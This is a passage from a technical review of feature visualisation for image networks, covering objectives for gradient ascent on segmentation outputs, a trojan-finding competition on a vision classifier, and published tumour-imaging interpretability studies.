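*Feature Accentuation* also shows how a natural-looking change can mislead. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the result contained bus-like features, although the network had detected none in the original. They suggest masking the result with an attribution map, so that viewers see changes only where the original photograph already activated the unit. *ProDG* (2026) also aims to make prototypes without a dataset, but it searches for prompts to an image generator, which again raises the question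 of what the generator contributes.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which Tagade and Rumbelow put their method to a harder test. The organisers' network had trojans, hidden faults that make it give a wrong label when a certain object appears. A spoon, for example, made it output "lawn mower" about 24% of the time. Contestants were given the wrong labels for four secret trojans and had to guess the objects that triggered them. Unlike the case studies, this test had right answers that the contestants didn't know.

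Using Prototype Generation, Tagade and Rumbelow correctly guessed spoon, carrot and chair, but they guessed a Christmas tree when the fourth object was a potted plant. The potted plant trojan worked 40% of the time, more often than the other three, so a weak effect doesn't explain the miss. Two of the five entries found all four objects. One of them used no images and ranked the names of concepts by how strongly they affected a class. The three correct guesses are encouraging for the prototypes, but the rules allowed any means of guessing, so the result doesn't show how much the prototypes contributed.

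Tagade and Rumbelow had to change the method to get these results. They rewarded differences between prototypes of the same class, and they replaced the logit with an objective based on cosine similarity because maximising the logit tended to produce the ordinary features of the class instead of the trojans. The original prototypes have the same weakness. A "lawn mower" prototype may show only a mower even though a spoon can trigger the label, so a feature's absence from a prototype is poor evidence that the class doesn't depend on it. Prototypes made with the new objective still tended to omit the trojans. They expect that finding trojans reliably would take larger batches and careful tuning, which may make the method hard to use at scale.

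## Choosing what to maximise in a segmentation network

A segmentation network has no single "car" logit for gradient ascent to raise. With C classes and a grid of H × W positions, its output is an array

$$z(x) \in \mathbb{R}^{C \times H \times W}$$

where $z_{c,p}$ is the logit of class c at position p. Back-propagation starts from a single number, so anyone who wants a "car" prototype first has to reduce the H × W numbers in the car score map to one. Each way of doing this defines a different optimisation problem, usually with a different best image.

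Attribution methods also need a single number, and most of the published experience with choosing one comes from them. Their heatmaps have been observed on trained networks, but the effects of the choice on synthesised images are mostly deduced from the formulas and architectures, and experiments could still overturn these deductions.

### Candidate objectives

The simplest objective is the logit at one position:

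$$J_{\text{position}} = z_{c,p}(x)$$

Maximising the class score at a single output position p favours evidence for the class inside the receptive field of p and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams* likewise maximises a single neuron, in a network that segments tumours in liver scans.

Single positions are impractical for attribution because a person would have to evaluate thousands of maps for one class in one image, as Gipiškis (2025) notes in *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*. This matters less for synthesis because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so away from the borders, the best image for one position should be roughly a shifted copy of the best image for another. The bigger weakness is that the logit can be high at one position and low at its neighbours, so the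 network might label a single pixel "car" and everything around it "road".

The mean logit covers the whole map. With n = HW positions, it is

$$J_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p z_{c,p}(x)$$

When the objective is the sum of a class's scores over all positions, a few extremely high scores can make up for many positions where the class is absent.

Taking the mean of the class probabilities limits what any one position can contribute:

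$$J_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p P_{c,p}(x)$$

Here $P_{c,p}$ is the probability of class c at position p, usually from a softmax over the classes. This objective favours an image that the network labels "car" almost everywhere. As in a classifier, the probability can also rise because the logits of other classes fall, and in a segmentation network this can happen separately at every pixel.

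A region M restricts the average to chosen positions:

$$J_{\text{region}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} z_{c,p}(x)$$

The image should then show the class inside M, but the objective doesn't directly constrain the labels outside it. Someone also has to supply M, and a few positions with extreme values inside it can still dominate the average.

A full target mask specifies a label $t_p$ for every position:

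$$J_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p \log P_{t_p,p}(x)$$

Schorr and colleagues describe pixel-wise cross-entropy as the most common training loss for segmentation. Maximising its negative for a target mask gives the most control over the layout, but large areas dominate the average. If a car covers 1% of the mask, an image of empty road can match the other 99%. Averaging the car positions and the remaining positions separately, then taking the mean of the two, would give the car half the weight.

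### Two images with four positions

Suppose the score map has only four positions. Image A gives the logits (20, 0, 0, 0) and image B gives (4, 4, 4, 4). For simplicity, assume the network makes a yes-or-no decision at each position with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is equivalent to a two-class softmax in which the other class's logit is fixed at 0.

| Objective | Image A | Image B |
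|---|---|---|
| Logit at the first position | **20** | 4 |
| Logit at the second position | 0 | **4** |
| Mean logit | **5** | 4 |
| Mean probability | 0.63 | **0.98** |
| Mean logit over the last two positions | 0 | **4** |
| Match to a mask covering all four positions | −0.52 | **−0.02** |
| Match to a mask covering only the first | **−0.52** | −3.02 |

The mean logit ranks A first, although A contains no evidence for the class at three of its four positions. The mean probability ranks B first, because raising the first logit from 4 to 20 adds less than 0.02 to the probability at that position. Neither ranking is wrong, since A better shows the strongest evidence for the class and B better shows a region that the network labels consistently.

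The objectives also give the ascent different gradients. The mean logit has a gradient of 1/4 at every position, whatever the current value. For the mean probability, the gradient at each position is σ(z)(1 − σ(z))/4, which is 0.0625 at a logit of 0, 0.0044 at 4 and about 0.00001 at −10. If a noise image starts with car logits near −10, ascent on the mean probability will hardly change it. As in a classifier, using the logarithm of the probability avoids this slow start. The logarithm still levels off at high logits, so one position can't dominate the objective.

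Another option is to keep the logits but cap them:

$$J_{\text{cap}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \min(z_{c,p}(x), \tau)$$

With τ = 4 and all four positions in M, A scores 1 and B scores 4. A sensible cap might be the typical logit of correctly labelled car pixels in photographs. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar limit in its attribution method. The method searches for the smallest part of a photograph that preserves the prediction in a chosen region. It penalises a position's score only for falling below its original value, so exceeding that value earns no credit.

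The number of positions labelled "car" doesn't work as an objective for gradient ascent, because it stays constant until a label flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In *TorchEsegeta* (Chatterjee, Das and colleagues, 2021), a software framework that extends attribution and feature visualisation tools to segmentation, the text describes summing the scores of all pixels predicted as a class, but the formula counts those pixels. Only the sum provides a useful gradient. The count is still worth reporting after the optimisation, because it distinguishes images like A from images like B.

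### What attribution methods chose

Most attribution work settled on the region sum. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method for classifiers. Grad-CAM takes the channels of one layer and gives each a weight, the average gradient of the class logit over all positions of that channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. Their version, Seg-Grad-CAM, replaces the class logit with

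$$\sum_{p \in M} z_{c,p}(x)$$

where M can be one pixel, one object or the whole image. For a fixed region, this sum is just |M| times the mean. In synthesis, the factor changes the balance with any penalty on the image. A penalty weight tuned for a region of 100 positions will be too weak, relative to the sum, for a region of 10,000.

Later methods kept the sum of logits but often took it over the region the network predicts. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) sums the logits inside the predicted polyp. This works for a photograph in which the network has found a polyp. When optimisation starts from noise, the network may predict no region, and then the sum is empty and provides no gradient. Once a region exists, maximising the sum favours enlarging it, whereas the mean can fall when pixels with low logits are added. Starting with a fixed region would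 avoid the empty sum.

A heatmap can be misleading even when the target is well chosen. In *Seg-XRes-CAM*, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau show that Seg-Grad-CAM loses the region's location when it averages the gradients across positions. Suppose a channel has activations (2, 6) at two positions, and the region score depends only on the first, with gradients (1, 0). The average gradient is 0.5, so the heatmap becomes (1, 3) and is brightest at the second position, which had no effect on the score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives (2, 0), which highlights only the first position.

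Seg-XRes-CAM does this multiplication, optionally after pooling the gradients over small windows. Hasany and colleagues compared it with RISE, which covers random parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. In examples from three networks, the Seg-XRes-CAM maps agreed better with RISE than the Seg-Grad-CAM maps did. The researchers also kept only the highlighted part of an image and checked whether the network still segmented the chosen region. Max pooling kept more of the image than mean pooling and preserved the prediction better. In one example, a bird, the prediction failed completely with mean pooling.

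These are only a few examples, but the argument about averaging does not depend on them. It also weakens the evidence from the street scene mentioned earlier, in which a "sky" heatmap highlighted a tree. Vinogradova and colleagues wrote only that the tree may be highly informative. Seg-Grad-CAM can highlight a tree because a channel that matters for sky elsewhere is also active on the tree, so the heatmap doesn't establish that the tree raised the sky score.

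Gradient ascent doesn't have this fault, because it uses every pixel's gradient without averaging. The attribution results therefore support the region sum as a workable target, but they can't show whether maximising it gives a recognisable image.

### Surroundings and the background class

Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, made a change similar to that in Seg-XRes-CAM. For the cars in a Cityscapes image, Seg-Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the sky, trees and street, while their method highlighted only pixels related to cars. They consider the tighter map more accurate, which is plausible given the averaging fault. However, the network may really use the surroundings, in which case a map confined to the cars would be inaccurate.

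Hoyer and colleagues give examples of an object's surroundings affecting how a network labels it. A network labelled a cow standing on a road as a horse, but labelled it correctly when they removed everything around the animal. In a street scene, the network labelled a cyclist's legs "rider" and upper body "person", and the bicycle affected only the "rider" label.

They also built a controlled test from handwritten digits on textured backgrounds. In one version of the training data, one texture appeared if and only if a particular digit was present. In another, all textures were equally likely with every digit. They report that their method, which covers parts of the image, located the learned bias precisely, whereas the gradient heatmaps were noisy and unsuitable. The same data would be a good test for synthesis. If a network has learned the bias, optimising an image for the digit inside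 a region should produce the texture outside it.

The region objective allows surroundings to form outside M, because the receptive fields of positions in M extend beyond it and the gradient therefore changes pixels there too. An image optimised for "car" in the middle could acquire road below, even though the objective contains no road logit. With a full target mask, the optimiser draws road wherever the mask specifies it, so the road is not evidence that the car score depends on it.

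One can test whether the surroundings contribute to the car score by replacing everything outside M with grey and measuring the score again. A large drop would suggest that the surroundings helped. Grey is also an unusual context, so repeating the test with several fillings would be safer.

Many segmentation networks have a background class for everything outside the named classes. A prototype of such a mixture would have little meaning, but the class still competes at every pixel. If a position has a "car" logit of 6 and a background logit of 9, a high mean car logit hides the fact that the network labels the position background. The margin shows this directly:

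$$z_{c,p} - \max_{k \neq c} z_{k,p}$$

The margin is −3 here, and it becomes positive only when "car" has the highest logit. An optimiser maximising the margin could lower the other classes' logits without adding any car to the image. Maximising the probability has the same weakness. The margin is more useful for checking an image made by maximising logits.

### Repeated texture and borrowed shapes

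An objective that averages over the whole map favours patterns that the optimiser can repeat. For example, a complete car might fill a row of 12 positions and give each a logit of 5, while a wheel fills four positions and gives each a logit of 6. Three wheels would then fill the row with a mean logit of 6, compared with 5 for the car. The mean probability would also be higher for the wheels, though only slightly. Images optimised for a whole channel of a classifier contain repeated patterns for the same reason.

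How much the pattern repeats depends on how much the network uses the wider layout. If three wheels without a body lower each other's car scores, a complete car can score higher. Repetition would therefore suggest that the network responds to local parts regardless of their arrangement. But the objective itself encourages repetition, so the result needs to be compared with an image optimised for one position or a small region.

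Repetition is also less of a problem for "stuff", such as road and sky, than for "things", such as cars. A surface that fills the image is a reasonable prototype of road, but an image covered in wheels is a poor prototype of a car. *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) divides the 19 Cityscapes classes into 8 things and 11 kinds of stuff.

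A car-shaped mask discourages the repetition, but if a car-shaped object then appears inside it, the outline may come entirely from the mask. Even a mask taken from a real photograph adds information about size, position and viewpoint that didn't come from the network.

Comparing masks can separate the two sources. For example, one could optimise "car" inside a car outline, the same outline upside down, and a rectangle of equal area. Similar scores for all three would suggest that the network hardly uses the outline. A higher score for the upright outline would be evidence that shape matters, if the result holds over several random starts.

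There is no agreed standard for what an explanation of a segmentation should show. Gipiškis asks whether it should cover the whole object or just its boundary, and whether the most important features might lie outside the object. Prototypes are ambiguous in the same way, since an image that fills a region with car paint shows a different part of the task from one that draws a sharp edge around the region.

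### Moving the mask with the image

Random shifts suppress noise in classifiers, but they require an extra step when the objective depends on position. For a transformation τ, the region has to move as well:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{1}{|\tau(M)|}\sum_{p \in \tau(M)} z_{c,p}(\tau(x))\right]$$

If M stays fixed while the image shifts, the optimiser has to satisfy the objective for every shifted copy. With a region 100 pixels wide and shifts of up to 24 pixels either way, it can do this by extending the class over 148 pixels. A fixed full target mask instead creates a conflict near the outline, where the same part of the image must count as car after one shift and as road after another. This should blur the edge.

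The size of the error depends on the spacing of the score grid. A 16-pixel shift is half a cell in a network with one score every 32 pixels, but two cells in a DeepLab network with one every 8. It is therefore better to transform the mask at full image resolution and then reduce it to the score grid.

Class labels are often stored as numbers, so rotating or rescaling them with ordinary interpolation can produce wrong labels. A point halfway between class 3 and class 5 would become class 4, which may be something unrelated. Taking the nearest label avoids this. The average should also leave out any positions that a shift has filled with padding.

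### Skip connections and dilation

In a U-Net, an optimiser can raise a logit through the deep layers or through the feature maps that the skip connections copy past them. Suppose for simplicity that a logit is the sum of a deep part and a shallow part, and that their gradients with respect to the image are at right angles. In a small gradient ascent step, each part then rises in proportion to the squared length of its gradient. If the shallow gradient is three times as long as the deep one, the shallow part rises nine times as fast.

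The result could be an image full of fine edges and texture, with little sign of a whole object. It could be faithful to the final logit yet show poorly what the deep layers contribute. One could test this by holding the copied maps at their values for a neutral image and letting only the deep path change. But the decoder was not trained on that combination, so the constrained image would have to be compared with the unconstrained one rather than replace it.

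Heatmaps show a related difference between layers. In their U-Net, Vinogradova and colleagues generally found the bottleneck, where the grid is smallest, more informative than layers near the output. Heatmaps from the first layers showed edges, and those from the decoder looked more like the final segmentation as the layers got closer to the output. Schorr and colleagues likewise describe smoother heatmaps from the end of the encoder and more detailed ones from the decoder. These heatmaps don't show what gradient ascent would produce, but the bottleneck is an attractive place to choose a unit. The feature maps copied from the encoder join the computation only after it, so a channel there behaves much like a channel in a classifier.

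Dilated convolution may add a grid pattern to the visualisation, because its filters skip positions. With two consecutive layers of width-3 filters at dilation rate 2, the output at position 0 depends only on inputs at positions −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so its gradient does not reach the positions in between. Outputs at even positions never depend on inputs at odd positions, so the optimiser can develop two interleaved patterns independently.

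Mixing the rates closes the gaps without making the gradient even. Take three layers at rates 1, 2 and 4, as in Yu and Koltun's design, with all weights equal to 1 and no other operations. The gradient of a single output over the 15 positions it depends on is

$$1,\,1,\,2,\,1,\,3,\,2,\,3,\,1,\,3,\,2,\,3,\,1,\,2,\,1,\,1$$

Three ordinary layers would give 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1, which rises and falls smoothly. In this linear example, averaging over all outputs evens out the grid pattern, because every input position away from the border then gets the same total, but maximising a single output position leaves the pattern in place. Trained weights could weaken or strengthen it, and the ordinary layers before the dilated ones would smooth it somewhat. A visible grid in a synthesised image is therefore a reason to suspect the architecture before concluding that the network associates that texture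 with the class.

### Networks that predict whole masks

All the objectives so far assume one score map per class. Mask2Former, the network that Cheng and colleagues introduced, has a different kind of output. It uses a set of learned vectors called queries, 100 by default. A transformer updates them with information from the image, and each query then produces one mask and one class prediction. *Rethinking Query-based Transformer for Continual Image Segmentation* (2025) writes the output as N pairs

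$$(c_i, m_i), \qquad c_i \in \mathbb{R}^C,\; m_i \in \mathbb{R}^{H \times W}$$

A query can also predict "no object", as *A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024) notes.

This leaves two quantities to maximise. Raising only the "car" probability of a query could produce an image in which the query predicts a car but has a tiny mask. Raising only its mask could give a large, confident region that the query assigns to another class or to no object. A score map for the class can combine the two over all queries:

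$$S_{c,p} = \sum_i P_i(c)\,\sigma(m_{i,p})$$

Here $P_i(c)$ is the probability that query i gives to class c, and $m_{i,p}$ is its mask logit at position p. The earlier objectives can then use S in place of the class probability. However, the product scales the gradient of each factor by the other. If the class probability is 0.001, the mask gets only a thousandth of its usual gradient. Adding the logarithms for one chosen query avoids this:

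$$J_i = \log P_i(c) + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \log \sigma(m_{i,p})$$

Some evidence suggests that a single query can be a sensible unit to maximise. *RbA* (2022) counted how often each of the 100 queries in a Mask2Former model confidently predicted each class on driving images from a dataset not used to train the model. For every known class, one query made most of the predictions. The researchers expected this because training matches queries to class masks. A "car" prototype for that network could start with the query that usually predicts cars. The pattern can't hold unchanged in a task that requires a separate mask for every car, because each query produces only one mask.

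Mask2Former also complicates gradient ascent. In each decoder layer, a query reads image features only from inside the mask that the previous layer predicted, although information from outside the mask can still arrive indirectly through earlier image layers and other queries. The network thresholds the mask at a probability of 0.5, and this step has no useful gradient. A small change to the image can suddenly add or remove a region that the query reads, but the gradient does not reflect this change. The final mask from a noise image may therefore depend heavily on the first rough masks, which makes several random starts more important here than in a network with fixed connections.

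Segment Anything, a model from Meta, requires a further change of unit. A user marks a point or draws a box, and the model outlines the object there without naming its class. It has no "car" output to maximise. The nearest equivalent is the mean mask logit over a region M for a given prompt q:

$$J_q = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} m_p(x, q)$$

The resulting image would show what makes the model treat M as one object when the prompt is q. A car, a dark square and a patch of carpet might all satisfy this objective equally well. The prompt must move with the image under random shifts, or a point that started on the object may end up beside it. To study cars in such a model, one would have to find a channel or direction in its image encoder that responds to them and visualise that instead. Photographs with labelled cars could help find the direction, but then the person who chose the photographs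 would be defining the class, rather than the model's list of outputs.

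## Experiments with synthesised images on segmentation networks

Few researchers have published images made by running gradient ascent on a segmentation network. Three studies that did so date from 2018 and 2019, and all concern tumours. Each used a different method to evaluate its images, and these differences matter more than the images, which are hard for non-specialists to interpret.

### Hidden channels in three brain-tumour networks

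In *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019) trained three networks on BraTS 2018, a public collection of MRI scans of people with gliomas, a type of brain tumour. All three networks process two-dimensional slices of the brain rather than whole volumes. The DenseUnet and the ResUnet are U-Nets with encoders taken from two families of classifier. The SimUnet resembles the ResUnet but has neither skip connections nor the shorter residual connections, which let a signal bypass a few layers.

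The researchers measured accuracy with the Dice score. For a predicted region A and a labelled region B it is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If both regions cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the score is 0.8. These are the scores on 48 scans that the networks had not seen in training:

| Region | DenseUnet | ResUnet | SimUnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.830 | 0.788 | 0.743 |
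| Tumour core | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.693 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.523 |

The whole tumour includes the swelling (oedema) around it. The core excludes the swelling, and the enhancing part is the tissue that appears bright after an injection of contrast agent.

A photograph has three colour channels, but a BraTS slice has four, one for each type of MRI scan: T1, T1 with contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR. Gradient ascent therefore has to produce four greyscale images at once. A bright patch means different things in different images, since oedema is bright on FLAIR and active tumour is bright on T1 with contrast. In real scans, the outlines of the brain also line up across all four images. Total variation does not enforce this alignment, because it compares neighbouring pixels only within each channel.

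The study maximised channels in hidden layers, so it produced no prototype of "tumour" as a class. With Φ(x) for the activation of the chosen channel, the objective was in substance

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \Phi(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2 - \zeta R_{TV}(x) - \gamma L(x, s)$$

The first penalty limits extreme pixel values (λ was about 10⁻⁴) and the second smooths the image (ζ was about 10⁻⁵). The last term (γ was about 10⁻²) pulls the image towards s, the average of the input scans, so a mean prototype forms part of the image prior. At each step the program also shifted the image at random by about 8 pixels and rotated it by about 10 degrees.

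That last term needs a closer look, because it can put content into the picture. It compares small pieces of the two images:

$$L(x,s) = \sum_{i,j} \bigl[k(x_i,x_j) + k(s_i,s_j) - 2k(x_i,s_j)\bigr], \qquad k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The function k is 1 for identical pieces and close to 0 for very different ones. L is zero when both images contain the same pieces, in any order. For example, if x = (0, 1), s = (1, 0) and q = k(0, 1), then comparing either image with itself gives 2 + 2q, and so does comparing the two with each other. L is therefore 0, even though the two are mirror images.

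If the pieces are single pixels, the term can match the brightness values of an average scan but not its layout. Yet Natekar and colleagues report that increasing γ, the weight of the average scan, brings the picture closer to an ellipse, like the outline of a brain. The pieces may have been larger, such as whole rows of pixels; the formula does not specify their size. Either way, because γ affects the shape, an ellipse in one of these pictures is poor evidence that the channel detects brain outlines.

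The experiment's printed formulas appear to contain two mistakes. The objective adds γL instead of subtracting it, which would reward images for differing from the average scan. The total variation formula omits the absolute values, so the differences along a row would cancel out except at its ends.

Without constraints, the ascent produced repeating patterns full of high-frequency noise, much as it does in classifiers, but adding constraints produced distinct shapes and textures. Random shifts made the most difference, and even a shift of two or three pixels removed much of the noise. The researchers suggest that the shapes may represent tumour structures, but write that it isn't clear whether the pictures faithfully reflect what the channels detect. They found the patterns harder to interpret than those from networks trained on photographs, and left an evaluation with radiologists to later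 work.

The study gives little basis for saying how the pictures change with depth. It shows successive layers of the ResUnet using one randomly selected channel per layer. Channels in the same layer can respond to quite different things, so differences between the pictures may be due to the choice of channel as much as to the layer.

The study also does not compare the three architectures by their synthesised images. Such a comparison would be difficult because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey, networks of different depths often need different optimisation settings. A difference between two images could then come from the settings. The comparison would still be worth trying with the ResUnet and the SimUnet. If skip connections do fill synthesised images with fine edges, the SimUnet's images should have fewer such edges. The test would not isolate the effect of skip connections,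 since the SimUnet also lacks residual connections and segments less accurately.

### What came from real scans in the same study

The study's more specific findings come from two other methods, both using real scans. With Network Dissection, which compares where a channel is most active with labelled regions, the researchers found channels that matched the whole tumour or the oedema. Other channels seemed to pick out grey and white matter. The networks had no labels for these tissues, so the researchers identified these channels by eye. They found similar specialisation in all three networks.

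To apply Grad-CAM, Natekar and colleagues averaged each class's output map into one number and computed heatmaps for successive layers. In the DenseUnet and the ResUnet, the heatmaps settled on the tumour within the first few layers, but in the SimUnet they did so only in the last few. Natekar and colleagues conclude that skip and residual connections help early layers locate the tumour. They also describe the networks as working from large structures to small ones, starting with the background, then the brain, the tumour and its parts. However, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can misplace the highlights, which weakens both conclusions.

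The 2024 review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes later work by Kori and others that reports a different order, with edges in the lower layers and the tumour in the upper ones. Both accounts can be true, because a layer may contain channels that respond only to edges while the edges that matter most for the output lie around the tumour.

The synthesised images do not support the claims about specialised channels or the order of processing. The researchers could, however, have tested the images against the results of Network Dissection, which had already identified a channel that is active on the whole tumour. An image optimised for that channel ought to contain something tumour-like, with the right brightness in each of the four types of scan, and the network ought to label it as tumour. If it did not, either the image or the channel's match with the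 labels would be misleading. In their conclusion, the researchers propose relating the two sets of results, but they did not do so.

### A class score at a single pixel

A year earlier, Lahiani, Gildenblat and colleagues had come closer to a class prototype in *Generalizing multistain immunohistochemistry tissue segmentation using one-shot color deconvolution deep neural networks* (2018). They worked with 77 microscope slides of bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The slides were stained in nine different ways, which give the same tissue very different colours. Their network labels each pixel as tumour, healthy tissue, necrosis (dead tissue) or background.

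To cope with this, they put two extra layers in front of a U-Net. The filters in these layers are one pixel wide, so they can mix the colours at a pixel but can't respond to its neighbours. The first layer has six filters, one for each main colour among the stains. On 26 test slides, the extra layers, together with a few other changes to the U-Net, raised the F1 score for tumour from 0.52 to 0.88. (For pixel labels, F1 is the same quantity as Dice.)

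The team first maximised the six filters, starting from noise, and obtained images in the colours of the stains and one white image for the background. This is a useful check of the procedure because each filter computes a weighted sum of three colour values, so the colour that maximises it can also be read from its three weights. The exact shade is less informative. If the only limit is that values must stay between 0 and 1, the ascent eventually pushes each of the three to 0 or 1, which leaves eight possible colours. Any other shade depends on when the ascent stops or on some further constraint.

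Lahiani and colleagues then repeated the ascent for one class at a single output pixel. The image for tissue showed regularly arranged cell nuclei both near the target pixel and far from it. The images for tumour and necrosis showed large, dense, distorted nuclei close to the target. They infer that the network uses a wider area to recognise healthy tissue than to recognise tumour or necrosis. An objective averaged over the whole map could hardly have revealed this difference, because it would have filled the image with nuclei for every class.

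The comparison method was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of the class score over several noisy copies of a real image. On real slides, too, the important pixels spread further for tissue than for the other two classes. Image synthesis starts from noise and SmoothGrad starts from a slide, so their agreement is evidence that the network doesn't show this pattern only on strange inputs.

But both methods could be wrong in the same way. Suppose that for every class a pixel's influence halves with each 20 pixels of distance from the target, and that the gradients for tissue are four times as large overall. After the same number of steps, the tissue pattern will be visible 40 pixels further out, and a heatmap with a fixed threshold will also extend 40 pixels further, even though the network uses the same area for every class. The radius that contains half of the total gradient would avoid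 this problem, because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradients. Averaging this radius over many slides would replace an observation by eye with a measurement.

The images also leave out something the network must use to distinguish tumour from necrosis. The paper describes the images for both classes in the same words, yet the network reaches F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.80 on them respectively. Maximising the difference between the tumour and necrosis logits at the target pixel would be a more direct way to look for what separates the classes.

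### Measuring the image during the ascent

Judging the final image by eye is especially unreliable with medical scans. *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams*, by Vincent Couteaux and colleagues, instead measures properties of the image as gradient ascent raises a neuron's activation, and plots them as curves. The network segments liver tumours in CT scans from LiTS, a public challenge dataset.

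The properties are radiomic features, numbers that radiologists and physicists use to describe the brightness, texture and shape of a region. Sphericity, for example, compares a shape's surface area with that of a ball of the same volume, so a ball scores 1 and a cube about 0.81. Couteaux and colleagues call the network sensitive to a feature that changes markedly as the activation rises, and robust to one that hardly changes.

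The reasoning can be made exact for small steps. If g(x) is the feature and η the step size, then one step of gradient ascent on f changes the feature by about

$$g(x_{t+1}) - g(x_t) \approx \eta\, \nabla f(x_t) \cdot \nabla g(x_t)$$

The curve therefore records, step by step, how far the direction that raises the activation is also a direction that raises the feature.

In a simple example, an image is described by only two numbers, the brightness of a tumour, b, and of the liver around it, l, and the neuron responds to the contrast, f = l − b. Starting from b = 0.4 and l = 0.6 with a step size of 0.1, the ascent gives (0.3, 0.7) and then (0.2, 0.8). The contrast rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while the average brightness stays at 0.5. A viewer could hardly tell from the final picture, a dark tumour on a bright liver, whether overall brightness matters, but the curves show immediately that the ascent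 did not change it.

The example also shows how a curve can mislead. The neuron responds to how much darker the tumour is than its surroundings, so f doesn't change if b and l rise by the same amount. The tumour's brightness falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.2 because it is part of this contrast, which makes the network appear sensitive to brightness itself. Radiomic features often overlap in this way, so several curves may rise for a single reason.

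A flat curve also doesn't prove that a neuron is insensitive to a feature. If a neuron responds best to medium-sized tumours and the starting image contains one, optimisation will leave the size unchanged, however strongly the neuron depends on it. Shape features can only be measured from an outline, and if that outline comes from the network's own prediction, a change in sphericity reflects the output as much as the image. Changing one feature at a time in real scans, and checking whether the segmentation changes, would help with all of these problems.

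The controlled experiment is the strongest part of the study. According to *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), a review, it compared a network trained on real tumours with one trained on synthetic tumours. The network trained on real tumours was more sensitive to clinically important features, while the other also responded to other features. The experimenter decides which properties of synthetic tumours go with the label, and so knows something about what the network could have learned, independently of the method. The comparison also tests the method, because one that gave the same curves for any network would not have distinguished the two.

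The review also reports that the network was sensitive to brightness and sphericity, in line with medical knowledge. This is weaker support, because most people would have guessed both features beforehand, and a method that merely reproduced the look of typical tumours would have produced the same result.

### Newer networks and missing tests

All three studies predate the vision transformer (2020), so they offer no direct evidence about SegFormer (a transformer-based segmentation network), Segment Anything, or networks that add a segmentation layer to DINO features. They also don't cover satellite images, street scenes or depth estimation.

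Most of the literature uses other methods. In their 2024 survey, Gipiškis and colleagues sort explanations of segmentation into five families, none of which covers images synthesised to activate a unit. Of the 33 entries in their table of medical applications, only the liver study uses gradient ascent in this way. The nearest family is counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an image that alters the output. One such method turns a solid road marking into a dashed one, but this explains the response to one scene rather than what a unit responds to in general. Gipiškis and colleagues also note that there is little research on interpreting transformers for segmentation, compared with convolutional networks.

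The experiments are hard to count in full because reviews file them under other headings. The table in the survey omits both the brain-tumour study and the one on stained slides. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) includes the brain-tumour study, but only for its use of Network Dissection, and lists the liver study under "concept attribution". Papers also use the term "feature visualisation" for other methods. *Boosting Segment Anything Model to Generalize Visually Non-Salient Scenarios* (2026), which adapts Segment Anything to objects that barely stand out from their surroundings, has a part headed "Feature Visualization" that shows the model's internal feature maps and attention maps for real images, with no synthesised images. There may well be further experiments in papers whose titles and abstracts don't mention them. A lack of software probably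 doesn't explain the shortage, since TorchEsegeta has offered feature visualisation for segmentation networks since 2021.

None of the three studies measured path similarity, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced only in 2023, and none ran tests with people. Natekar and colleagues postponed such tests, Lahiani and colleagues compared their images by eye, and the survey classes the liver study's evaluation as quantitative, meaning that it involved no human subjects. As of May 2024, Gipiškis and colleagues knew of no paper devoted to evaluating segmentation explanations of any kind.

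Path similarity would need some adaptation for medical scans. Two slices of different brains, one with a tumour and one without, are alike in most places, so the baselines for "same class" and "different class" would be nearly the same. Comparing activations only at positions inside the tumour, and at matching positions in healthy brains, should separate the baselines better. For a synthesised image, the region M used in the objective could supply those positions.

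## Finding segmentation prototypes in real images

Most researchers who wanted prototypes for segmentation took them from photographs or scans instead of synthesising them. Segmentation datasets suit this well because they come with an outline of every object, which a program can use to find which positions in a layer correspond to a car and which to the road.

### Averaging inside a mask

Masked average pooling uses those outlines directly. Let $f_i$ be the list of channel activations at position i, and let $B_i$ be 1 inside the object and 0 outside. The prototype vector is the average over the inside:

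$$c = \frac{\sum_i B_i f_i}{\sum_i B_i}$$

Replacing $B_i$ with $1 - B_i$ gives the average for the background. Each pixel then gets the label of the nearest average.

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. Two positions lie on a car, with activations (4, 0) and (2, 2), and two on the road, with (0, 4) and (0, 2). The averages are (3, 1) for the car and (0, 3) for the road. A new pixel with activations (2, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from the car average and 8 from the road average, so it counts as car.

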